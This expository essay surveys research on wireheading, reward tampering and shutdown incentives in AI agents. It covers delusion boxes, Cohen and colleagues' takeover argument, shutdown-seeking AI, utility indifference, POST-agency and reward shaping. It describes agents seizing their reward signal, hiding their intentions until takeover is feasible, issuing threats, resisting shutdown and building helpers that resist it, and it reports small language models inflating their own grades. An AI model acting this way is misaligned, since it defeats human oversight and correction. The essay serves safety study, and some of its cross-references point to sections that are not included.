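When a robot is rewarded for tidying a room, a camera photographs the room, a program scores the picture, and the robot receives the score as a number. A capable robot could earn a high number by tidying up, or by tampering with the camera, the program or the number itself. Such tampering is called wireheading, which means that an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what its designer meant to reward. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food (Africa and Ting, 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*).

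An agent that has set its own reward to the maximum seems to have nothing more to gain, so whether it stops acting depends on whether it could lose the reward signal again.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and its world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a small program. The box runs this program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes only the result. The four agents considered in the paper are variants of the idealized learner AIXI and differ mainly in what they maximize.

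The reward-seeking agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so it programs the box to replace that number with 1. It does so even if it isn't sure the box exists. Let P be its probability that there is a box, and r the average reward it expects if there is one but it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most Pr + (1 − P), because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box whenever P is above 1/(2 − r), and possibly at lower values. This threshold is two thirds when r is 0.5.

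The goal-seeking agent gets a single point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the point's value. The box can show the agent the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If faking success takes two steps and real success takes five, the agent uses the box when P is above 1/8.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce perfectly predictable observations, which hide the complicated world from it.

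The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It learns nothing about the outside world from a sequence it wrote itself, so it has a reason to leave the box alone. Ring and Orseau argue that it would not consistently use the box, and they recommend this agent as the best basis for a general AI.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialized utility function. That agent only seeks to learn, so a designer who wants a tidy room needs an agent with a different utility function.

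Ring and Orseau then let the world overwrite an agent's code, and compare the four agents with a survival agent, which gets a point for every step on which its code is intact. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zeros. The reward-seeking agent gets 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 afterward, just as the survival agent does, so the two have the same optimal behavior.

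| Agent | Uses the box? | What it does about survival |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Yes | Acts just like the survival agent |
| Goal-seeking | Usually | May look for a safe place first, or pursue the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Yes | Needs to survive, but the box hides dangers from it |
| Knowledge-seeking | Not consistently | Protects itself so that it can keep learning |

The reward-seeking agent has an advantage here because it only needs to falsify one number and can keep watching the world for threats. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it sees. It will make prediction errors if it looks outside to check for danger, but it may not survive long if it doesn't look.

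### What it is worth to protect the signal

Africa and Ting prove that an optimal agent manipulates the signal at every step if manipulation is available in every state and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1. With a discount factor of γ, manipulating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), the most any future can be worth. A step of honest work therefore loses at least 1 − r, and later rewards cannot make up for it.

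With γ at 0.99, the captured signal is worth 100. But this assumes that nobody can ever take the signal away. Suppose instead that at each step the agent has a probability p of losing it for good, after which it earns nothing. The value V of holding the signal is then the reward now plus the discounted value of still holding it at the next step:

V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, so V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

A 1 percent risk per step cuts the value from 100 to about 50. Reducing that risk to 0.1 percent raises the value to about 91, so the agent would give up as much as 40 points at once for the protection, or as much as 45 percent of its reward at every step for as long as it held the signal.

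| Discount factor | Value at 1% risk | Value at 0.1% risk | Value at no risk | Largest share of reward worth paying to cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 500.3 | 1,000 | 82% |

An agent that has captured its signal therefore keeps working even though the signal's value stays the same, like the robot that stood still but had to keep holding the gate.

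More protection brings diminishing returns. With γ at 0.99, reducing the risk again, from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, is worth at most 8 percent of the agent's reward, and removing the remaining risk is worth only 1 percent. If protection lowered its reward, the agent would at some point stop adding more protection. But an agent that has set its reward to 1 receives 1 however hard it works. A designer's penalty for using energy won't restrain the agent either if the penalty reaches it through the signal it now controls.

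The agent has no reason to keep working in any of these cases:

- Nothing can take the signal away.
- The agent doesn't foresee that it could lose the signal. It may, for instance, have gone so long without an accident that it now considers itself safe.
- It has a short horizon. An agent with γ at 0 counts only the next reward, so a wall that it would finish tomorrow is worthless to it.
- It can't lower the risk, perhaps because the hardware fails at random whatever it does.

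Even then, the agent might wander about, because idling ties with every other action that leaves the signal alone.

Maintenance can also begin before the agent has captured anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the best tampering policy includes preventing people from switching the agent off or undoing the tampering, so a clever agent would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. An agent might expect 60 points from honest work, 100 from a successful capture and none from a failed one. Like the AI that already had 90 points to lose, it should work honestly as long as its chance of success is below 60 percent. It may wait even longer if it expects its chances to improve. While it waits, its behavior would give people no sign of what it would do later.

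### The endless fortress

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably never stop securing its signal, with fatal results for humanity. Their main example, described in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

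The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number in front of the camera, and both explanations fit everything it has seen so far. It can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera.

Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and running the test means giving up one step's reward. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can collect an extra 0.4 at every later step, which is worth 39.6 when γ is 0.99. The test is then worthwhile if the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of more than about 1.5 percent. When γ is 0.5, the extra reward is worth at most 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 the agent would give up, so it never runs the test.

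The general argument makes six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations of how its world works, including where its reward comes from.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It doesn't start out with a strong bias toward the explanation that its designers intended.
4. It can test the competing explanations cheaply.
5. If we can't find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough actions available can probably do it.
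6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Some systems don't fit these assumptions. For an agent that has only ever seen simulated chessboards, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning might be far simpler than the hypothesis that it comes from a memory cell in a computer. An agent with a short horizon gains too little from experiments. If people physically isolate an agent until its task is over, there may be good theoretical reasons to think it can't reach its reward signal in time. But a company that wants an agent to make long-term plans in the real world has commercial reasons not to build it in any of these ways.

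The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that its habit doesn't impair its thinking. It could glue a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and still plan brilliantly to stop anyone from removing the photograph. More energy can always make the camera a little safer from people, cosmic rays or a comet, so the agent would compete with us for all available energy.

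This does follow for an agent that only maximizes its reward and loses none of it by building defenses. But discounting makes protection against remote threats worth almost nothing, as it did for the red car. Any other preference, or the slightest chance that construction would damage the camera, would outweigh the benefit of a comet shield. The main danger to people comes much earlier, when the agent still has large risks to remove, including people.

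### Would a trained agent want the signal?

These arguments assume that the agent values reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, argues that an agent trained with reward probably won't come to value it above all else. In the most common training methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led the agent to act as it did. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to notice trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin, whether or not the robot ever thinks about reward.

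Suppose this robot later learns that pressing a certain button would produce reward. It also understands that pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, so it would pick up less trash. Since it wants the trash in the bin, it doesn't press the button. The essay suggests that people usually avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it didn't produce creatures that care only about that. He concedes that AIXI would wirehead, since it maximizes reward by definition, but doesn't think this is relevant to systems people actually train.

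Cohen answers that an agent can't do some tasks well without deliberately pursuing reward. If an agent has 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games, it has to work out what produces reward in each one and then do more of it. This seems right for such tasks, and an agent that learns this strategy might use it elsewhere. The robot with the trash, by contrast, already knows what it wants before it finds the button. So the disagreement is largely about whether an agent's goals are settled by the end of training or it still has to discover them from its rewards.

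Turner has since become less confident about language models. They are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about getting reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training won't make them seek reward for its own sake.

Another reply concerns how an agent evaluates changes to itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, the program can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, it only needs to prevent anyone from changing the function back, so this agent also ends up guarding against interference.

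Suppose the program's utility is the share of games it wins, which is now half. If it changes its utility function, it will have no reason to play well and will lose every game. What the change is worth depends on how the program evaluates it:

| How the program evaluates the future | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 0.5 | 1 |
| By its present function, without foreseeing that it will play worse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
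| By its present function, foreseeing that it will play worse | 0.5 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent evaluates the future as in the bottom row. An agent that evaluates it as in the middle row is dangerous because it assigns the same value to all the options and could ruin itself by accident.

"Harmless" here means only that the agent won't change its own goals for the worse. If its present utility function is the reward it receives, it will keep that function and use a delusion box to feed itself false rewards. Preventing this as well requires a utility function that scores the state of the world rather than the signal the agent receives. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility on the agent's model of its environment. A robot built this way would predict that gluing a photograph of a tidy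 room to its camera leaves the toys on the floor, and would give that plan a score of zero.

This is a good answer to wireheading, provided that the robot's model is accurate and that its designer can specify a tidy room in the model's terms. But it doesn't make the robot more likely to rest. A wireheaded robot has a reason to guard its camera, and a robot that values the real room has the same reason to guard the room. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its utility function, since a robot with different goals might not tidy up.

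### Small systems with a tamperable reward

Africa and Ting tested their prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models did a task and then graded their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. When an outside measure of quality was the reward, both figures were about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got about 75 percent of the answers right, so an agent that controls its reward doesn't necessarily abandon its task. The models had no need to protect their control of the grading, because nobody could take it away from them during training.

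Some designers hope that capping an agent's reward would make tampering with it pointless. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with simulated agents that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each agent also had three hunger-like "needs" and earned reward for relieving them, up to a total of 0.75 per attempt. Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero.

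With this action, only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet abandoning the task was not optimal. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more than 0.75 by reaching the goal, and the best plans found used the reset once or twice and then completed the task. The trained agents acted almost at random until time ran out, neither resting nor standing guard. Their failure came from learning rather than from what the reward favored.

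When Metoyer penalized agents by 0.1 each time they reset their needs, they returned to the task in all 20 runs. A penalty of 0.01 had this effect in only three runs. The agents could not reset the penalty itself, and a penalty works on a wireheaded agent only if the agent can't reset it.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about a similar shortcut in living things. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that organisms act to keep their surprise low, where the surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability. Critics object that an animal's best strategy would then be to find a dark, quiet room and never leave, which is known as the dark-room problem. The room would replace a complicated world with a predictable one, as the delusion box does for the prediction-seeking agent.

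Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the problem in a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that an observation is surprising only relative to a model of what to expect. An animal that expects light, food and company will find an empty dark room very surprising and leave, while cave animals, which expect darkness, will stay.

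For example, suppose a creature's model treats each moment separately, giving darkness a probability of 5 percent and dividing the rest equally among eight daylight scenes. Each moment of darkness then has a surprise of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and each daylight scene only about 3.1, so the creature's surprise is lower outside. If the world stays the same but the model divides daylight into 32 equally likely scenes, each has a surprise of about 5.1 bits, and the creature's surprise is lower in the dark room.

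Thornton, the theorist, objects that an agent's behavior then depends entirely on its expectations. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimize surprise and all see a patch of pink. The first expects images to consist of colored blobs, so it does nothing. The second expects fine texture everywhere, so it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The third tries to sharpen the edges of the patch and crashes into a barrier. The fourth understands football, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

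Friston answers that expectations aren't arbitrary, because evolution favors the model with the lowest average surprise in a given environment. The philosopher Clark doubts that this picks out one kind of creature, since many different animals live successfully in the same wood. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) gives the objection some support by showing that what minimizes free energy depends on whether the model includes preferences. Thornton's objection seems right about settling, because neither "minimize surprise" nor "maximize utility" determines whether an agent rests until somebody specifies what the agent expects or values.

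In a later reply, *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent that wants little surprise over a long period has to learn how its world works, so it will leave the dark room and accept more surprise now for less later. In their mathematics, this curiosity, a reward for gaining information, follows from looking ahead and doesn't have to be added by hand. They were answering Sun and Firestone's charge that the usual replies make the theory untestable. They concede that their account may not explain in detail why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters.

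Curiosity gives the agent a reason to leave the dark room, but it may not keep the agent out. In a finite world that never changes, the agent will eventually have little left to learn, and its built-in expectations will then determine where it settles. If those favor the dark room, it will go back, though it will still have to come out for food unless the room is full of nutrients, as Clark notes it could be for some possible species.

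## Proposals for agents that accept or seek an end

Most of the agents described so far lose something when somebody switches them off, so they have a reason to prevent it. Designers could instead build an agent that gains from shutdown, or one that won't give anything up to avoid it.

### An agent whose only goal is shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. If nothing stopped it, such a system would press its off switch immediately. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent like that is fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson would therefore put a barrier between the system and its switch, and remove the barrier once the system has finished a job. For example, people could lock the switch in a safe and offer the system the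 code in return for its work.

One advantage of giving an AI the goal of shutting down is that the goal is easy to state. A designer who wants an AI to promote human flourishing has to explain what that is, whereas "shutdown" can mean that the system's use of computing power falls below some threshold. In training, people could reward the system whenever it presses a shutdown button. But the system might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it.

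An agent that achieves the goal of being off also has no work left. After painting a car red, an agent can keep checking the color and guarding the car, but an agent that is off can't act. An agent with this goal also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because while it is still thinking, it can be certain that it isn't off.

The barrier can also serve as an alarm. If opening the safe takes advanced hacking skills, a system that develops them should use them to reach the switch, and people will learn what it can do before it harms anyone. But this assumes that opening the safe is the system's easiest way to get shut down.

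### Threats

A system that wants to be off could misbehave to get people to switch it off. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 point to the system and its discount factor is 0.9. Its job takes ten steps and leads to shutdown 99 percent of the time, so doing the job is worth 0.99 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The system could instead make a threat, which takes two steps and works half the time. If the threat fails, people never switch the system off. The threat is worth 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41, so the system makes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the job is worth about 0.90 and the threat only 0.49, so the system does its job. Greater patience therefore makes this system more willing to work, although it makes most agents resist shutdown more.

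Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to misbehavior with a slow shutdown, in which people first cut the system's computing power so far that it can't cause trouble. If shutdown came only 20 steps after a threat, even a threat that was certain to work would be worth just 0.12 to the impatient system.

However, people may not stick to this policy. If the threat is serious enough, they will want to switch the system off at once, and a system that foresees this has a reason to make serious threats. Goldstein and Robinson mention that people could allow an immediate shutdown if a system tried to disempower them, but that would reward the attempt.

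They also argue that manipulation is a decisive objection only if nobody can design effective barriers to it, and that people can learn from each failure because the system ends up shut down. That is reasonable if a system that should draw cute animals starts drawing disturbing pictures, but less reassuring if the system can do serious damage before anyone gives in and shuts it down.

They also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only to test the development process, and then building agents with more useful goals. But the agents people used would then have no built-in alarm.

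### Making sure of staying off

What a shutdown-seeking agent does about restarts depends on what earns it points.

| What earns a point | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|
| The first shutdown only | Shut down as soon as it can |
| Each shutdown | Get people to restart it as often as possible |
| Each step spent off | Prevent anyone from restarting it |

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it spends off, with a discount factor of 0.99. If each step off carries a 1 percent chance that somebody restarts it permanently, shutting down now is worth about 50 points. A shutdown that nobody can reverse is worth 100. The agent would therefore stay on for up to 68 more steps if it could use them to make a restart impossible.

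Tyler warns in *Stopping Superintelligence* that a machine instructed to do nothing after a certain date might destroy itself to make sure it complies, and that this could have side effects if it used, say, a nuclear bomb. Goldstein and Robinson add that a system might try to destroy the whole world if it regarded all its copies as parts of itself. An agent that cares only about its first shutdown has no reason to cause such destruction, because a later restart wouldn't undo its success. The designer would have to make sure that training produced this goal and not one of the others in the table.

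### Calling off the helpers

Switching off a machine may not stop its work, because any machines it built or contractors it hired could carry on without it. Tyler therefore proposes a quiescent state, a period before switch-off during which the machine's utility depends on not doing the things that used to earn it utility.

Suppose a mining machine earns a point for every ounce of gold until the end of Thursday. On Friday and Saturday it loses a point for every ounce that it or its helpers mine, and on Sunday people switch it off. If a helper kept mining 10 ounces a day, the machine would lose 20 points, so it will stop the helper if doing so takes less than 20 points' worth of effort.

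The fixed date matters because the machine can't postpone Friday. If the quiet period instead began whenever somebody asked for it, the machine would have a reason to prevent the request.

Tyler also notes a dilemma about what happens after the switch-off. If the machine still values gold mined after Sunday, it could tell its helpers to stop on Friday and start again on Monday. If it values nothing after Sunday, it has no reason to avoid leaving behind a mine that floods on Monday. He hopes that a machine that is idle when people switch it off will stay idle, and he recommends regular inspections. The quiet period gives a machine a reason to stop its helpers, but not to stop them permanently.

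### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Tyler also suggests that designers could keep the utility of being off equal to the expected utility of staying on. Nate Soares and colleagues developed a similar idea, utility indifference, in 2015.

Suppose a robot expects to score 10 points in a short run and 40 in a long one. If it leaves its off button alone, short and long runs are equally likely, so it expects 25 points on average. If it blocks the button, it loses 1 point in either case, but the chance of a long run rises to 95 percent. Its expected score is then 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 39 = 37.5, so an ordinary maximizer blocks the button.

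If the designer adds 30 points whenever people end the run early, leaving the button alone is worth 40 points and blocking it is worth 39, so the robot leaves it alone. With a bonus below about 27.8 points, the robot goes back to blocking the button. With a bonus above 30, it prefers the short run and has a reason to get somebody to press the button. The designer would also have to change the bonus whenever the robot's prospects changed. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be considerably harder to train an agent with such exact weights than one that simply wants to be off.

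### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that doesn't compare short runs with long ones at all. Its preferences meet two conditions:

1. It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

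The robot would have no preference between a short run worth 10 and a long run worth 40, or between that short run and a long run worth 41, although it prefers the long run worth 41 to the one worth 40. We can't rank all these runs on a single scale, because the short run would have to equal both long ones. But such preferences are common. Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

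These preferences are incomplete. His earlier theorem, that useful agents rarely lack a preference about shutdown, assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to this agent.

A robot deciding about its button can't be sure how long its run will be, so it is choosing between gambles. Thornley extends the proposal to gambles with three further conditions. The agent then has preferences only between gambles that allow the same set of run lengths, though the odds of each length can differ.

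He argues that the same lengths will be possible under every option a competent agent has. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that probability, whatever it later saw, and might accept absurd bets against that length. Blocking the button and leaving it alone therefore allow the same lengths, but with different odds. If the agent had no preference between the two, it would choose at random and sometimes block the button.

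### Why the agent leaves its button alone

The proof also requires that the agent won't accept a loss to shift probability between prospects when it has no preference among them. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which flavor you get for free, and you have no preference among the flavors. You wouldn't pay the server a dollar to make one of them more likely.

For the robot, the argument goes like this:

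1. Split each option by length. Leaving the button alone gives 10 in a short run and 40 in a long one, and blocking it gives 9 or 39.
2. The robot has no preference between the short run worth 10 and the long run worth 40, because their lengths differ.
3. At each length, blocking is worse by 1 point. Its only other effect is to change the odds of the two lengths.
4. Blocking therefore means accepting a loss to shift probability between prospects among which the robot has no preference. By the condition above, the robot reliably leaves the button alone.

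The agent's choice did not depend on the 95 percent chance of a long run, and it would be the same if the chance were 99.99 percent. Thornley calls this property neutrality. A neutral agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good at every run length and better at some run length.

He concludes that the agent won't resist shutdown when it has many options by assuming that it never chooses an option if it prefers another available one. He also assumes that for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good at every length and better at some length. He thinks this second assumption is almost always true, because resistance uses time and energy that the agent could spend on its goals.

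Neutrality doesn't determine what the agent chooses when one option is better in short runs and another is better in long ones. Suppose the robot could spend its first steps on preparation, which would leave it with 6 points in a short run and 45 in a long one. Thornley proves that under some extra conditions, the agent picks the option with the highest sum of utilities across the different lengths, regardless of how probable each length is.

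| Option | Short run | Long run | Chance of long run | Expected total | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 40 | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| Block it | 9 | 39 | 95% | 37.5 | 48 |
| Leave it alone and prepare | 6 | 45 | 50% | 25.5 | 51 |

The extra conditions are that the agent maximizes expected utility among runs of the same length, that its preferences are transitive, and that it is indifferent to replacing part of a gamble with something equally good. Runs of different lengths also need a common utility scale. Designers can set one by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles, so that in a 50/50 gamble between a short run and a long one, a gain of 1 point in one exactly offsets a loss of 1 point in the other.

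We can then prove that the robot prefers preparing to just leaving the button alone:

1. Let A be an even gamble between a short run worth 6 and a long run worth 44.5. Preparing is as good as A in a short run and better in a long one, so by neutrality the robot prefers preparing to A.
2. Take 4.25 points from the long run in A and add them to the short run. This gives a gamble B, between 10.25 and 40.25. By the yardstick, the robot is indifferent between A and B.
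3. B is better than leaving the button alone at both lengths, so by neutrality the robot prefers B.
4. By transitivity, the robot prefers preparing to leaving the button alone.

The result doesn't depend on the odds of the two lengths, because neutrality applies whatever they are. With more than two lengths, we can repeat the second step on two at a time.

The agent behaves like a maximizer that is certain it can't influence when people will shut it down. Designers can make it plan as if early shutdown were unlikely by choosing a measure that gives long runs more weight.

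### When resistance isn't costly

An agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because that was the most convenient site. Moving the factory would be worse for its goals, so the agent gives up nothing by blocking the switch. Thornley answers that people can install several switches, and that the agent is very unlikely to cover them all by chance.

The case is harder if the robot learns something from surviving. Suppose a long run after a successful block would show the robot that it is powerful, so it expects 60 points in that case instead of 39. Blocking then has a sum of 69, which is higher than either other option. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power, so the robot would make feeble attempts, which would probably fail. This reply depends on what the robot treats as evidence, which designers may not be able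 to control.

### The cost in usefulness

Users often care how long an agent runs, even if the agent doesn't. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Working leads to early shutdown 1 percent of the time, and stealing 99 percent. If the agent avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100. On average, working earns $100 and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns more for either run length ($2 against $1 in a short run, and $102 against $101 in a long one), so an agent that is neutral about run length steals.

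Thornley, who gives this example, replies that the agent would let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. People could then try as many times as they needed to make it useful, provided that neutrality itself worked the first time.

Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will have more money if he doesn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In Thorstad's example game, an agent can press a button to lengthen its run and collect more coins. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 1,000, an agent that picks the length at random averages about 500. An ordinary agent gets 1,000, and the gap grows without limit as the number of coins rises. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and suggests that people who overestimate the risk of shutdown resistance may accept it unnecessarily.

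The loss could be even larger than in his game. If both lengths are possible whatever the agent does, and pressing the button takes a little effort, a neutral agent never presses it.

Thornley considers a similar analogy and replies that the agent makes no mistake by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer the long run to the short one the way the taxpayer prefers freedom to jail. That is correct, but the user does prefer the long run, so the agent is still less useful to the user.

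The loss of usefulness is limited, though, because only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory. A robot hit by a car may not receive that signal for years, so it weighs crossing the road now against crossing later as an ordinary agent would. It can also charge its battery and make long-term investments. The agent is less useful mainly when its conduct affects whether people switch it off, because it lacks the ordinary incentive to behave well enough to be kept running.

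### Would the missing preferences last?

An agent with incomplete preferences can end up worse off after a series of trades. It might swap a long run worth 41 for a short run worth 10, and then swap that for a long run worth 40, having no preference against either trade. An agent that foresaw this might rewrite itself to have complete preferences.

Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any long run worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect present choices in this way. But an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can choose this way, and it clearly can.

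This shows that the robot doesn't need to change its preferences, and it also has a reason to keep them. If it turned itself into an ordinary maximizer, it would block its button and get 9 points instead of 10, or 39 instead of 40. By its present preferences, that is worse at each length. This argument assumes that the robot judges changes to itself by its present preferences and foresees how it would behave afterward, the same conditions that made self-modification harmless for the chess program.

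Further training by people may be a bigger threat. If longer runs usually earn more reward, ordinary training could teach an agent to prefer them. Researchers are working on training methods to prevent this, for example in *Towards shutdownable agents*.

### Would the helpers stop too?

Thornley expects that a neutral agent wanting helpers would copy itself, since copying is easy and the copies would also be neutral. To get a different kind of helper, the agent would probably have to train one, and would then have to work out how to make it do what the agent wants. This is plausible, but the agent could also hire a system that someone else had already trained.

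A neutral agent can even have reason to build a helper that resists shutdown. In a case that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, an agent has already earned $2, and a coin toss will determine whether it can earn another $3. If the toss goes badly, the agent earns nothing more and people shut it down late. If the toss goes well, there is an 80 percent chance that people shut it down early, before it can earn the $3. The agent can reduce that chance to 20 percent by building a robot before the toss that will resist shutdown if the toss goes well.

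Short runs are worth $2 either way. But the robot raises the share of long runs that follow good news from one in six to four in nine, which raises the average value of a long run from $2.50 to about $3.33. So the agent builds the robot, even though the agent itself wouldn't resist shutdown after learning how the coin landed.

Thornley replies that building the robot would take resources. If it cost the agent $1 in every run, the sum over lengths would fall from $4.50 to about $3.33, so the agent wouldn't build it. But a robot that cost less than about 42 cents would still be worth building, so people would have to keep such helpers expensive or watch for them.

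The agent's helpers might also keep running after it shuts down. If the agent values paperclips made at any time, it does better by leaving its helpers running, however long it runs itself. The proposal may therefore also need something like Tyler's quiet period.

### Putting the instruction first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also argue for incomplete preferences, but they mean people's preferences. In their model, an AI learns what a person wants from her choices. A person who can't compare two options may choose one today and the other tomorrow, so she will look irrational to the AI. An AI that considers her irrational and is sure it knows what she wants has less reason to let her overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the AI should allow for incomparable options and remain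 uncertain about her preferences.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose ranked, or "non-Archimedean", utilities, in which no amount of a lower-ranked value can outweigh any amount of a higher-ranked one. The AI first compares its options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. A task worth 1,000 points would outweigh a 100-point penalty for evading shutdown, but under a ranking no task could outweigh the instruction. When the person wants the AI to stay on, the first comparison favors staying on. The researchers acknowledge that this dependence on what the person asks for is hard to learn from examples of people's choices.

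Thornley's robot never weighs a short run against a long one, while a robot with ranked utilities can prefer long runs, however strongly, as long as it puts the instruction first.

A strict ranking can keep an uncertain robot from ever starting its task. Suppose the robot can never be completely sure that it hasn't missed an instruction, but each check makes it a little surer. If its first priority is to minimize the chance of disobeying, it will always check again instead of working on the task, however valuable the task is. A small penalty for each check stopped the agent that doubted its own work, but it wouldn't stop this robot unless avoiding the penalty ranked equally with obeying the instruction. Designers could instead treat any chance of disobedience below some threshold as zero, but they would then have to decide how much risk to accept.

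## Experiments with trained agents

Proofs about optimal agents assume the agent already follows the best policy. None of the systems in the experiments below is optimal, so the experiments test training and can't confirm or refute the theorems. The experiments are most informative when we can also work out what an optimal agent would do with the same reward, because then we can tell how well an agent that circles or stalls has learned to maximize that reward.

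### The bicycle that never arrived

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to steer a bicycle to a goal. An untrained agent rarely reaches a distant goal by chance, so programmers often reward progress along the way, which is called reward shaping. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), the agent earned reward for moving closer to the goal and learned to ride in circles without ever arriving. In 2016, a boat in a racing game similarly kept hitting the same few targets instead of finishing the lap.

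The bicycle had probably learned its reward quite well. Suppose it earns 1 point for every meter it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. It then earns 10 points each time it rides a loop that goes 10 meters closer and back, and it can repeat the loop without limit. Arriving ends the ride, so a patient optimal agent would also circle unless the reward for arriving were very large.

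Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a cure, which they set out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds a bonus to each step of

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state).

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that the agent loses as much for moving away as it gains for moving closer. Without discounting, a round trip through states A, B and C then earns a total bonus of

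[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

With discounting, the potential of each intermediate state is still added once and subtracted once with the same weight, so it cancels. After n steps only the first and last potentials remain, and the total bonus is γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, −Φ(first state), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The bonus therefore gives an agent no new reason to circle, though it may still do so if the original reward favors circling.

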